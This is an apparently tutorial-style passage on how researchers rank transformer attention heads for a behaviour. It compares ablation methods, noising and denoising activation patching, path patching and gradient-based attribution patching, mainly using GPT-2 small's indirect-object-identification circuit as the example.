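# Identifying the attention heads behind a behaviour: selection methods and their sensitivity to data and random seeds

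## Attention heads, target behaviours and what it means to rank them

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another, and even a small model has more than a hundred heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often want to know which heads matter for a particular behaviour. They usually give every head a number, called the head score, then sort the heads by score and keep the top few as the selected set. Researchers then treat those heads as the mechanism in later work, so it matters whether another hundred prompts, or another random seed, would have produced the same list.

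### What an attention head computes

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised a description of this stack that nearly all work on heads now takes for granted. Each position has a running total, the residual stream, equal to the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, a logit, for each vocabulary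 item, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

The residual stream at position $j$ is a vector $x_j$. An attention head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every position, takes the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, determine how much of each value vector $v_j$ goes into $r_i$. They come from a softmax over products of the form $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so they sum to one for each $i$.

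A head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matrices determine where it reads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries over and writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. This matters for ranking heads because a head can have a striking attention pattern and still write something that no later layer uses.

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together in the residual stream. Researchers can therefore score heads one at a time by removing one head's term from the sum and leaving the others unchanged. But later heads and MLPs transform the whole sum nonlinearly, so removing one term also changes what they do, and the effects of two heads on the final answer need not add.

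Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in total. The notation L9H9 means layer 9, head 9, with both counts starting from zero. Some papers write 9.9 for the same head.

### A running example: indirect object identification

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences about one person giving something to another. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this.

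- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted prompt: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"
- Target metric: logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John"

The correct continuation of the clean prompt is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so no name repeats and the rule can't single one out. Wang and colleagues generated both types of prompt from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names.

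The target metric is the number used to measure the behaviour, and the choice of metric can affect how well the model appears to perform. Over 100,000 clean prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. On a single prompt, that difference would mean odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task.

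Most head studies use the logit difference. It cancels anything that raises both names equally, so it isolates the choice between them but gives a score of zero to a head that only contributes "a person's name comes next". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the metric partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Some studies rescale it. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, uses a version calibrated to keep a head's score between 0 and 1. Rescaling with the same constants for every head makes the scores easier to read without changing the order of the heads.

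The corrupted prompt needs as much thought because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, comparing two prompts can only reveal components that deal with the difference between them. Suppose the corrupted prompt were "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer changes to "John", but a name still occurs twice, so a component that registers only repetition behaves the same way on both prompts and the comparison misses it. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names would reveal it.

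By intervening on heads and tracing their influence backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy that name into the output |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |
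| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated subject, "John" |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Supply the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
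| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy each token's identity one position forward, which the induction heads rely on |

Later authors often treat this list as the closest thing to a known correct answer, but its membership is partly arbitrary. Wang and colleagues included the eight backup heads using a 2% threshold on their effect after the name movers were removed. They call this threshold arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The list also covers only attention heads. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, which no ranking of heads can show.

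### What a ranking is for, and what "relevant" can mean

Researchers rank heads in IOI to explain a mechanism, but rankings also have practical uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work that steers a model by intervening on a few chosen heads, either to suppress toxic output or to shift the content of a text. It also reviews pruning, where engineers delete heads to make a model smaller. Early pruning work found that most of the 144 heads in the language model BERT contributed little. Steering depends on the top of the ranking being right, while pruning depends on the bottom. An explanation also needs the heads that push against the behaviour. The account of IOI is incomplete without the negative name movers, though nobody would pick them as the heads that produce the right name.

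All of these uses depend on the claim that a head is relevant to the behaviour, which can mean at least three things. The head may be necessary, meaning that removing its output impairs the behaviour. It may be sufficient, meaning that restoring its output recovers the behaviour in a run where the behaviour had been lost. Or its activity may only be correlated with the behaviour, in which case nobody yet knows whether the head contributes to it.

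Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that, even in tiny systems, a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If the output needs both A and B, losing either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not fix it. If the output needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and losing either does no harm while the other still works. Both arrangements occur in real transformers, where a late head may depend on an earlier one and a redundant head may replace another.

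Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both properties for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 IOI prompt pairs and activation patching, which replaces a head's output in one run with its output from a run on the paired prompt. Restoring the name mover L9H9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting L9H9 in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 caused the largest drop, 1.21, but restoring it alone changed the logit difference by −0.02, which ranked 133rd. The small effect of restoring L8H6 fits its role, which is to direct the attention of the name movers. The corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

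Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component restored from the clean run carries the effects of every earlier component that fed into it. The first result therefore does not show that L9H9 produces the answer on its own. Late heads tend to get high sufficiency scores because their outputs already contain the answer.

A group of heads that normally produces a behaviour is also not always necessary for it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Kadem and Zheng note more generally that if two components do the same job, removing either one suggests that neither matters, and only removing both shows otherwise. Removing one head at a time therefore tests whether that head is necessary when all the others are still there.

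For a whole set of heads, sufficiency usually means that the behaviour survives when everything outside the set is knocked out. The 26 IOI heads kept 87% of the original logit difference on that test. This is decent evidence for the set, but it does not show which of its heads were responsible for the behaviour.

Correlation is the weakest of the three. Kadem and Zheng review studies in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the model's predictions, and in which the heads with the highest attention weights were not the ones the task depended on. An attention pattern can suggest what a head might be doing, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses it.

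However heads are ranked, the ranking applies to the chosen prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied as part of a mechanism for tracking the width of a line of text. On broader data, the same head also linked the pieces of long words that the tokenizer had split, and linked the "1" of a year such as 1776 to the digits after it. A study of line breaks would correctly rank this head highly, but calling it "the line-width head" would leave out its other behaviours.

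### From prompts to a selected set

Getting from a behaviour to a set of heads takes five steps, and each involves a choice that another researcher could reasonably make differently.

1. Choose the prompts and the target metric. For IOI this includes deciding what the corrupted prompts change.
2. Score each head on each prompt, by intervening on it, by estimating the result of an intervention from gradients, or by observing its activity.
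3. Aggregate the scores over prompts, usually by taking the mean. The mean can hide a lot: for 22 of the 26 IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the sufficiency score varied so much between prompt pairs that its standard deviation exceeded the absolute value of its mean.
4. Select. The most common rule is top-k selection, which keeps the k heads with the highest scores.
5. Test the selected set, ideally on prompts that played no part in choosing it and against other sets of heads of the same size.

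### Measuring agreement

To tell whether a different choice at any step would have changed the result, we need a measure of how closely two rankings or two sets of heads agree.

Spearman rank correlation compares complete rankings. For $n$ heads without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of head $i$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give 0 on average. With 144 heads, two random rankings have a ρ between about −0.16 and 0.16 in 95% of cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a ρ of 0.51 between the necessity and sufficiency rankings for IOI with three-name corruption, so the rankings are clearly related and still far from interchangeable.

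The coefficient weights all heads equally, which is a drawback when only the top-ranked heads are of interest. The name mover L9H6 ranks 2nd for sufficiency and 142nd for necessity, nearly the largest gap possible among 144 heads, yet its term in the formula lowers ρ by only 0.04. Noise can reorder dozens of heads with scores near zero, and each of these changes in rank also affects ρ.

Top-k overlap depends only on which heads are selected. It is the number of heads that two top-k sets share, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number that appear in either set. If two top-20 sets share 16 heads, their overlap is 16/20, or 0.8. Together the sets contain 24 different heads, so their Jaccard index is 16/24, or about 0.67. Both figures describe the same agreement, so an overlap from one paper can't be compared directly with a Jaccard index from another.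 For sets of equal size, an overlap $o$ converts to a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$.

Neither figure means much without its chance level. Two sets of k heads drawn at random from $n$ share $k^2/n$ heads on average, so for top-20 sets in GPT-2 small the expected number is 400/144, or about 2.8. Agreement by luck rises quickly as the sets grow:

| Heads kept, out of 144 | Shared by chance | Overlap | Jaccard index |
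|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 14% | 0.08 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 72 | 36 | 50% | 0.33 |

According to the scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list, 19 of the 26 IOI heads rank in the top 26 for necessity (overlap 73%, Jaccard index 0.58) and 14 rank in the top 26 for sufficiency (54% and 0.37). Both counts are well above the 4.7 expected by chance, but a researcher who used only the sufficiency ranking would have missed nearly half of the published circuit.

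Even this chance level is lenient, because it assumes that every head in the model was equally likely to be selected, and methods often favour particular layers. If two methods each picked 20 heads at random from the 60 in layers 7 to 11, their sets would share 6.7 heads on average, more than twice the figure for the whole model, even though neither used any information about individual heads.

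## Scoring heads by intervention: ablation and activation patching

To score a head by intervention, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the head's output and records how much the target metric changes. The researcher chooses the replacement value and the prompt that the rest of the model processes. Either choice can change which heads score highest, even when the model, behaviour and metric stay the same.

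### What replaces the head's output

Let $Y(x)$ be the target metric on prompt $x$, let $h(x)$ be the head's normal output, and let $Y(x; a)$ be the metric when the vector $a$ replaces that output. The head's score under ablation is the mean of $Y(x) - Y(x; a)$ over the prompts, so it is positive if the metric is higher on average with the head's normal output than with $a$. The common kinds of ablation differ only in their choice of $a$.

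| Ablation | Replacement $a$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the head writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | The head's average output over a reference set of prompts | What happens if the head writes the same typical output every time? |
| Resample | The head's output on a randomly drawn prompt | What happens if the head responds to some other prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without any information from this head? |

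*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of how post-training changes the heads of reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation that depends on the prompt, $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt and later layers have adapted to it, zeroing the head may severely damage the model's performance, but its mean-ablation score is exactly zero because the replacement equals the original. An engineer who plans to delete the head needs the zero-ablation score, but that score is usually unnecessary for explaining how the model picks "Mary" over "John", since a constant vector can't carry information about which name occurs twice.

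*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads in preliminary tests. But a larger contrast doesn't make a score more accurate. The paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head when the alternative is to remove it completely.

Replacing a head's output with zeros or a mean can also give later layers an input they have never received before. The average of many name vectors, for instance, need not correspond to any name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to copy the head's output from a different prompt. Resample ablation draws that prompt at random. The replacement is then a real output of the head, but it can conflict with what the other heads are processing. In IOI, an S-inhibition head's output from a sentence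 that begins "When John and Mary" might make the name movers attend less to the correct name in a sentence that begins "When Mary and John".

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of whatever the head supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm that misleading or incoherent information in the replacement does to later computation. They want to measure deletion, so they look for the replacement with the least spoofing:

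$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L(x; a)$$

Here $L(x; a)$ is the loss of the ablated model, measured against the full model's own predictions. Li and Janson start $a$ at the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is an average over values of $a$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the prompt, so any damage they do beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing.

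Li and Janson measured this damage for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. They also compared each ranking with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a paired prompt with different names.

| Ablation | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
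|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

On this account, most of what zero, mean and resample ablation measured was spoofing. Zero ablation also produced the most unusual ranking. The correlations cover MLPs as well as heads, so we can't tell from them exactly how much the order of the heads changed. A small score under optimal ablation means only that the model could manage without the component if someone replaced its output with a well-chosen constant. The model doesn't have such a constant on its own.

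Zero and mean ablation can give different results for which head matters most. In one informal experiment described in a forum post, zeroing head 3 in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B cut the activity of a feature that responds to repeated phrases by 57%, the largest change in the layer. Mean ablation of the same head raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation, a rise of 14%, came from head 2, which had made almost no difference when zeroed. The experiment covered one layer of one model and measured a feature inside the network, so it shows only that the top-ranked head can change with the ablation method.

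### Patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a paired prompt, so the choice of pair narrows what the experiment tests. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, ablating a component may disrupt the answer to "The Colosseum is in" for many reasons. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies components that represent the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies those that deal with the landmark.

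Researchers can patch in either direction. For noising, they run the corrupted prompt $x'$ and save the head's output, then run the clean prompt $x$ with the saved output in place of the head's own. The score is the fall in the target metric. For denoising, they save the output from the clean prompt, insert it into the corrupted run and measure the rise. The averages over $N$ prompt pairs are

$$\text{noising} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,Y(x_i) - Y(x_i; h(x'_i))\,\big]$$

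$$\text{denoising} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,Y(x'_i; h(x_i)) - Y(x'_i)\,\big]$$

Noising and denoising both measure versions of the average indirect effect. In causal mediation analysis, an indirect effect is the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, in this case the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Judea Pearl's original definition of the "natural indirect effect" corresponds to denoising, but they follow a later convention that uses the same name for noising. Two papers can therefore report the indirect effect of the same head but be describing different experiments.

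A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why the direction of patching matters. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing.

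Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default, and Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) define activation patching this way in *HydraHead*. They use interpretability methods to decide which heads of a language model keep full attention and which get a substitute that needs less compute, and they take a negligible change under noising as a sign that a head is dispensable. This inference is unreliable when several heads could each do the same job. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind these methods, which deals poorly with effects that have several independently sufficient causes.

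### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes the input of every later layer. A large head score therefore doesn't reveal whether the head acts on the logits itself or works through other heads. Path patching restricts the change to the route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit. Their procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
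2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, and hold every other head at its clean output. Save the activation that the receiver would have under these conditions.
4. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite only the receiver with the saved activation, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route through them, but routes through MLPs stay open because Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute. They measure a head's direct effect on the answer by using the final residual stream state as the receiver.

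Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that patching head A can't tell apart. A might influence the output only through another component, B. Or A might influence the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching distinguishes the cases because it detects a direct connection from A to the output only in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Each path-patching score belongs to a connection between components, so ranking the scores ranks connections. It ranks heads only if all the connections have the same receiver, as they do for direct effects on the logits.

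### Why noising and denoising disagree

A single prompt pair allows four runs, because the head's output can be clean or corrupted, and so can everything else that reaches the later layers, namely the residual stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. In each run, the later layers compute as usual from these inputs.

| | Head corrupted | Head clean |
|---|---|---|
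| Surroundings corrupted | $Y_{00}$ | $Y_{01}$ |
| Surroundings clean | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{11}$ |

Denoising measures $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. Noising measures $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = \text{INT}$$

and therefore

$$\text{noising} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{INT}$$

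INT is the interaction effect, the amount by which the head's effect changes when its surroundings switch from corrupted to clean. It is zero if the contributions of the head and its surroundings are additive.

The logic gates described earlier give the extreme values of INT. If the metric is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, INT is +1 when the model needs both the head and its surroundings, and −1 when either alone is enough.

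The name mover L9H9 is close to the either-is-enough case. Over the 1,000 IOI pairs with three-name corruption, its pure indirect effect was 2.575 and its interaction effect was −2.281, so the noising score was

$$2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294$$

L9H9 falls from 1st place under denoising to 12th under noising because, in the clean run, the rest of the model already makes up for most of what the head would add. The interaction effect also accounts for the other large shifts in rank described earlier. For the name mover L9H6, it outweighs the pure effect (1.085 − 1.558 = −0.473), so corrupting the head in a clean run improves the answer. For the S-inhibition head L8H6, the pure effect is −0.021, and the high noising score comes entirely from an interaction effect of +1.236.

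Heimersheim and Nanda expected a head's effect to normally remain visible despite backup heads, because in one earlier study other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving 30%. If the pure effect represents a head's full contribution, this was too optimistic for IOI, where L9H9 keeps 11% of its effect and L9H6's effect changes sign.

The word "pure" can mislead here, because denoising also measures the head in a particular context, the corrupted one. If a researcher swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the noising experiment would become the denoising experiment, and its result would count as the pure effect, with the sign reversed. The derivation shows that the two directions differ by INT, but a head's importance under denoising still depends on the prompts.

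### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by signed score. The table shows how many heads from each IOI group are in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit.

| Group | Heads | In noising top 26 | In denoising top 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
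| Duplicate token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Noising underrates heads that copy the name. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. These heads supply information that the S-inhibition heads use, but restoring one of them in the three-name corrupted prompt has almost no effect because the rest of the circuit has no repetition to work with. Of these heads, the induction head L5H5 ranks highest under denoising, at 19th, compared with 2nd under noising.

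The contrast between noising and denoising is sharper among the top five heads. Noising ranks L8H6, L5H5, L7H9, L8H10 and L3H0 highest, while denoising ranks L9H9, L9H6, L10H0, L10H10 and L10H6 highest. The two lists share no heads, although all ten belong to the published circuit. A researcher who checked only one list against the circuit could therefore confirm every head on it and still miss half of the mechanism.

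Together, the two top-26 lists contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads, but also up to 19 heads from outside it. The three missing heads are the two negative name movers and the backup head L11H2. All three have negative scores in both directions, so a signed ranking puts them at the bottom. Ranking by absolute value would move the negative name mover L10H7 to 1st place under noising and 2nd under denoising, so the choice of ranking can determine whether a study reports this head at all.

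### When the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the noising and denoising rankings for several tasks and models. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model has to choose a verb form that matches the subject. In the Greater-Than task, it has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

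| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

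In the last two rows, knowing a head's rank in one direction says very little about its rank in the other.

The paper explains the pattern with a formula. Let $\delta_h$ be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in its surroundings. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_h^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target metric with respect to the residual stream, over the region between the four runs. The matrix measures how sharply the later layers curve. If they respond linearly there, $\bar{H}$ is zero and so is the interaction.

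A one-dimensional example shows why close prompt pairs agree. Suppose the metric is $z^2$, the head changes $z$ by $m$, and the surroundings change it by $b$. The interaction is $(z+m+b)^2 - (z+m)^2 - (z+b)^2 + z^2 = 2mb$. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, but the head's own effect, $2zm + m^2$, falls only to about half when $m$ is small compared with $z$. The interaction therefore shrinks faster than the head's effect as the prompts get closer.

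Similar wording in the clean and corrupted prompts is only a rough guide to whether the two scores will agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low correlation for Greater-Than to corrupted prompts that differ more from the clean ones. But that corruption changes only the last two digits of a year, hardly more text than a switch from singular to plural, and the correlation is 0.513, compared with 0.996 for the singular-to-plural switch. The formula's accuracy depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinear the later layers are. Neither can be seen in the prompts, so computing both scores is a more reliable check.

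The problem may not appear at all in artificial test models. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs, and in 99 of them every interaction effect was practically zero. A selection method can pass such a benchmark in either direction, yet the two directions can still produce very different lists of heads in a trained language model.

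Choosing close pairs to get agreement can also leave heads off the list. When the names in IOI only trade places, one name still occurs twice, and noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of these, L5H5, ranked 2nd under noising with three unrelated names. Agreement between the two directions is therefore not evidence that the list is complete.

### The case for keeping interactions

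Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against treating the interaction effect as contamination and reporting only the pure effect. Ranking by the pure effect would throw out the duplicate-token and previous-token heads and most of the induction heads, which the name movers depend on. They also regard the interaction as informative, and point to epidemiology, where researchers study interactions for their own sake. In one study of a stomach infection, alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, and an average over all ages would have hidden both findings.

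In IOI, the interaction effect was negative for all three name movers and five of the eight backup heads. It was positive for all 15 heads in the other groups. Combined with the pure effect, its sign separates three patterns:

- A head with a positive pure effect and a negative interaction matters less when the rest of the circuit is working, as the name movers do.
- A head with a pure effect near zero and a positive interaction contributes only in the right context. The induction heads fit this description.
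- A head with a negative pure effect and a positive interaction hurts the answer, but less so in the clean context. Both negative name movers behave this way.

This is a good argument for reporting both scores, which requires only a second set of runs. The signs are less useful for discovering what an unfamiliar head does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check them against known roles because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the groups by other means. They warn that interpreting the signs this way may fail where a model doesn't divide the work so neatly. A negative interaction also doesn't identify which other heads are compensating. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers were working.

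### The choice of corruption and metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, was the main study of patching practice before this work on interactions. Papers in 2023 differed widely in how they corrupted prompts and measured the result, and Zhang and Nanda tested whether these choices mattered. For IOI, they denoised one head at a time in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

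One experiment compared two ways of corrupting the second "John". Token replacement changes it to "Mary", which leaves a normal sentence with a different right answer. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the word's embedding. When effects were measured by the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while Gaussian noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Every head detected in the token-replacement runs belonged to the published circuit, but the runs missed many of the circuit's heads.

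Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. The name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts, but under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Under noise, the duplicate-token head L0H10 appeared to work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement wherever the task allows it.

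The position of the corrupted word also mattered. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John" allowed almost every technique to detect all three name movers, the heads that write the answer. A researcher who corrupted only the second "John" would have concluded that most of these heads were unimportant.

Zhang and Nanda's main warning about metrics was that probability can miss harmful heads because it can't fall below zero. After token replacement, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching in a head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and the detection threshold was a fall of 0.027. The negative name mover L11H10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, so probability missed both negative name movers, while the logit difference still detected them.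 This was one reason they preferred the logit difference. They considered KL divergence a reasonable alternative. It compares the model's whole output distribution with the clean one, so it also registers heads that change the output without affecting the choice between the two names.

Zhang and Nanda's advice on metrics has held up better than any single recipe for corruption. They tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to future work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later made that comparison, and their results complicate the recommendation. Swapping names keeps the prompts realistic and makes noising and denoising agree, but it also causes noising to miss the induction heads. Using three unrelated names reveals these heads and makes the choice of direction matter much more. Zhang and Nanda's most durable advice is probably to try several corruptions.

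Rescaling can cause trouble too. Many studies divide the denoising effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a small transformer with 16 heads that recognises the particle jets produced by top quarks. Zero ablation ranked head L1H3 second, with an average drop of 1.469 in the logit difference. Its rescaled denoising score was −2.48. (They call the experiment path patching, but it replaces the head's whole output and leaves every later route open.)

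The average logit difference was 0.021 in the clean runs and 0.089 in the corrupted runs, a gap of −0.068. Dividing a patch's effect by this gap reverses its sign and magnifies it about fifteenfold. On these averages, L1H3's score of −2.48 means that patching it raised the logit difference by about 0.17. Patching L0H1, which had the best score at +4.25, lowered it by about 0.29. Rai and Ganguly infer that L1H3's output is useful only alongside the right signal from earlier heads. The negative score can't establish this, but they have separate evidence for it, because adding L1H3 to four heads that were already active improved the classifier markedly. A rescaled score is hard to interpret unless the corruption clearly damages the behaviour, so authors who use one should also report the gap.

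Exact scores also take a lot of compute, since every head needs its own run for each prompt pair and direction. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, patching in both directions takes 288,000 runs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) intervened separately on 1,024 heads for each of nine tasks, in two checkpoints from reinforcement learning, one dense and one 75% sparse. The top-ten lists from the two checkpoints had a mean Jaccard index of 0.00585, whether heads were ranked by mean ablation or by activation patching. That mean would result if the two lists shared one head in one task and none in the other eight.

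## Estimating intervention effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a run for every head, so the compute it needs grows with the size of the model. The language model Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and scoring them all on 200 prompt pairs in one direction takes just over a million patched runs. Splitting each head's effect by word position multiplies the number of runs again. Exhaustive patching is infeasible for single neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens in *AtP*.

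Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes how to score every component from the same three passes: a forward pass on each prompt of the pair and one backward pass. The backward pass, which is also used in training, starts from a single output number and works back through the network to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every activation.

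### A first-order estimate

For one prompt pair, the noising score is $Y(x) - Y(x; h(x'))$. Suppose everything else about the clean run stays fixed and only the inserted vector $a$ varies. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $Y(x; a)$ with respect to $a$, taken at the head's normal output $h(x)$. A first-order Taylor expansion continues the metric in a straight line from that point:

$$Y(x; h(x')) \approx Y(x) + \big(h(x') - h(x)\big)^\top g(x)$$

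The estimate is therefore the change in the head's output times the gradient of the metric. Denoising uses the same change with the gradient from the corrupted run:

$$\text{noising} \approx \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)^\top g(x), \qquad \text{denoising} \approx \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)^\top g(x')$$

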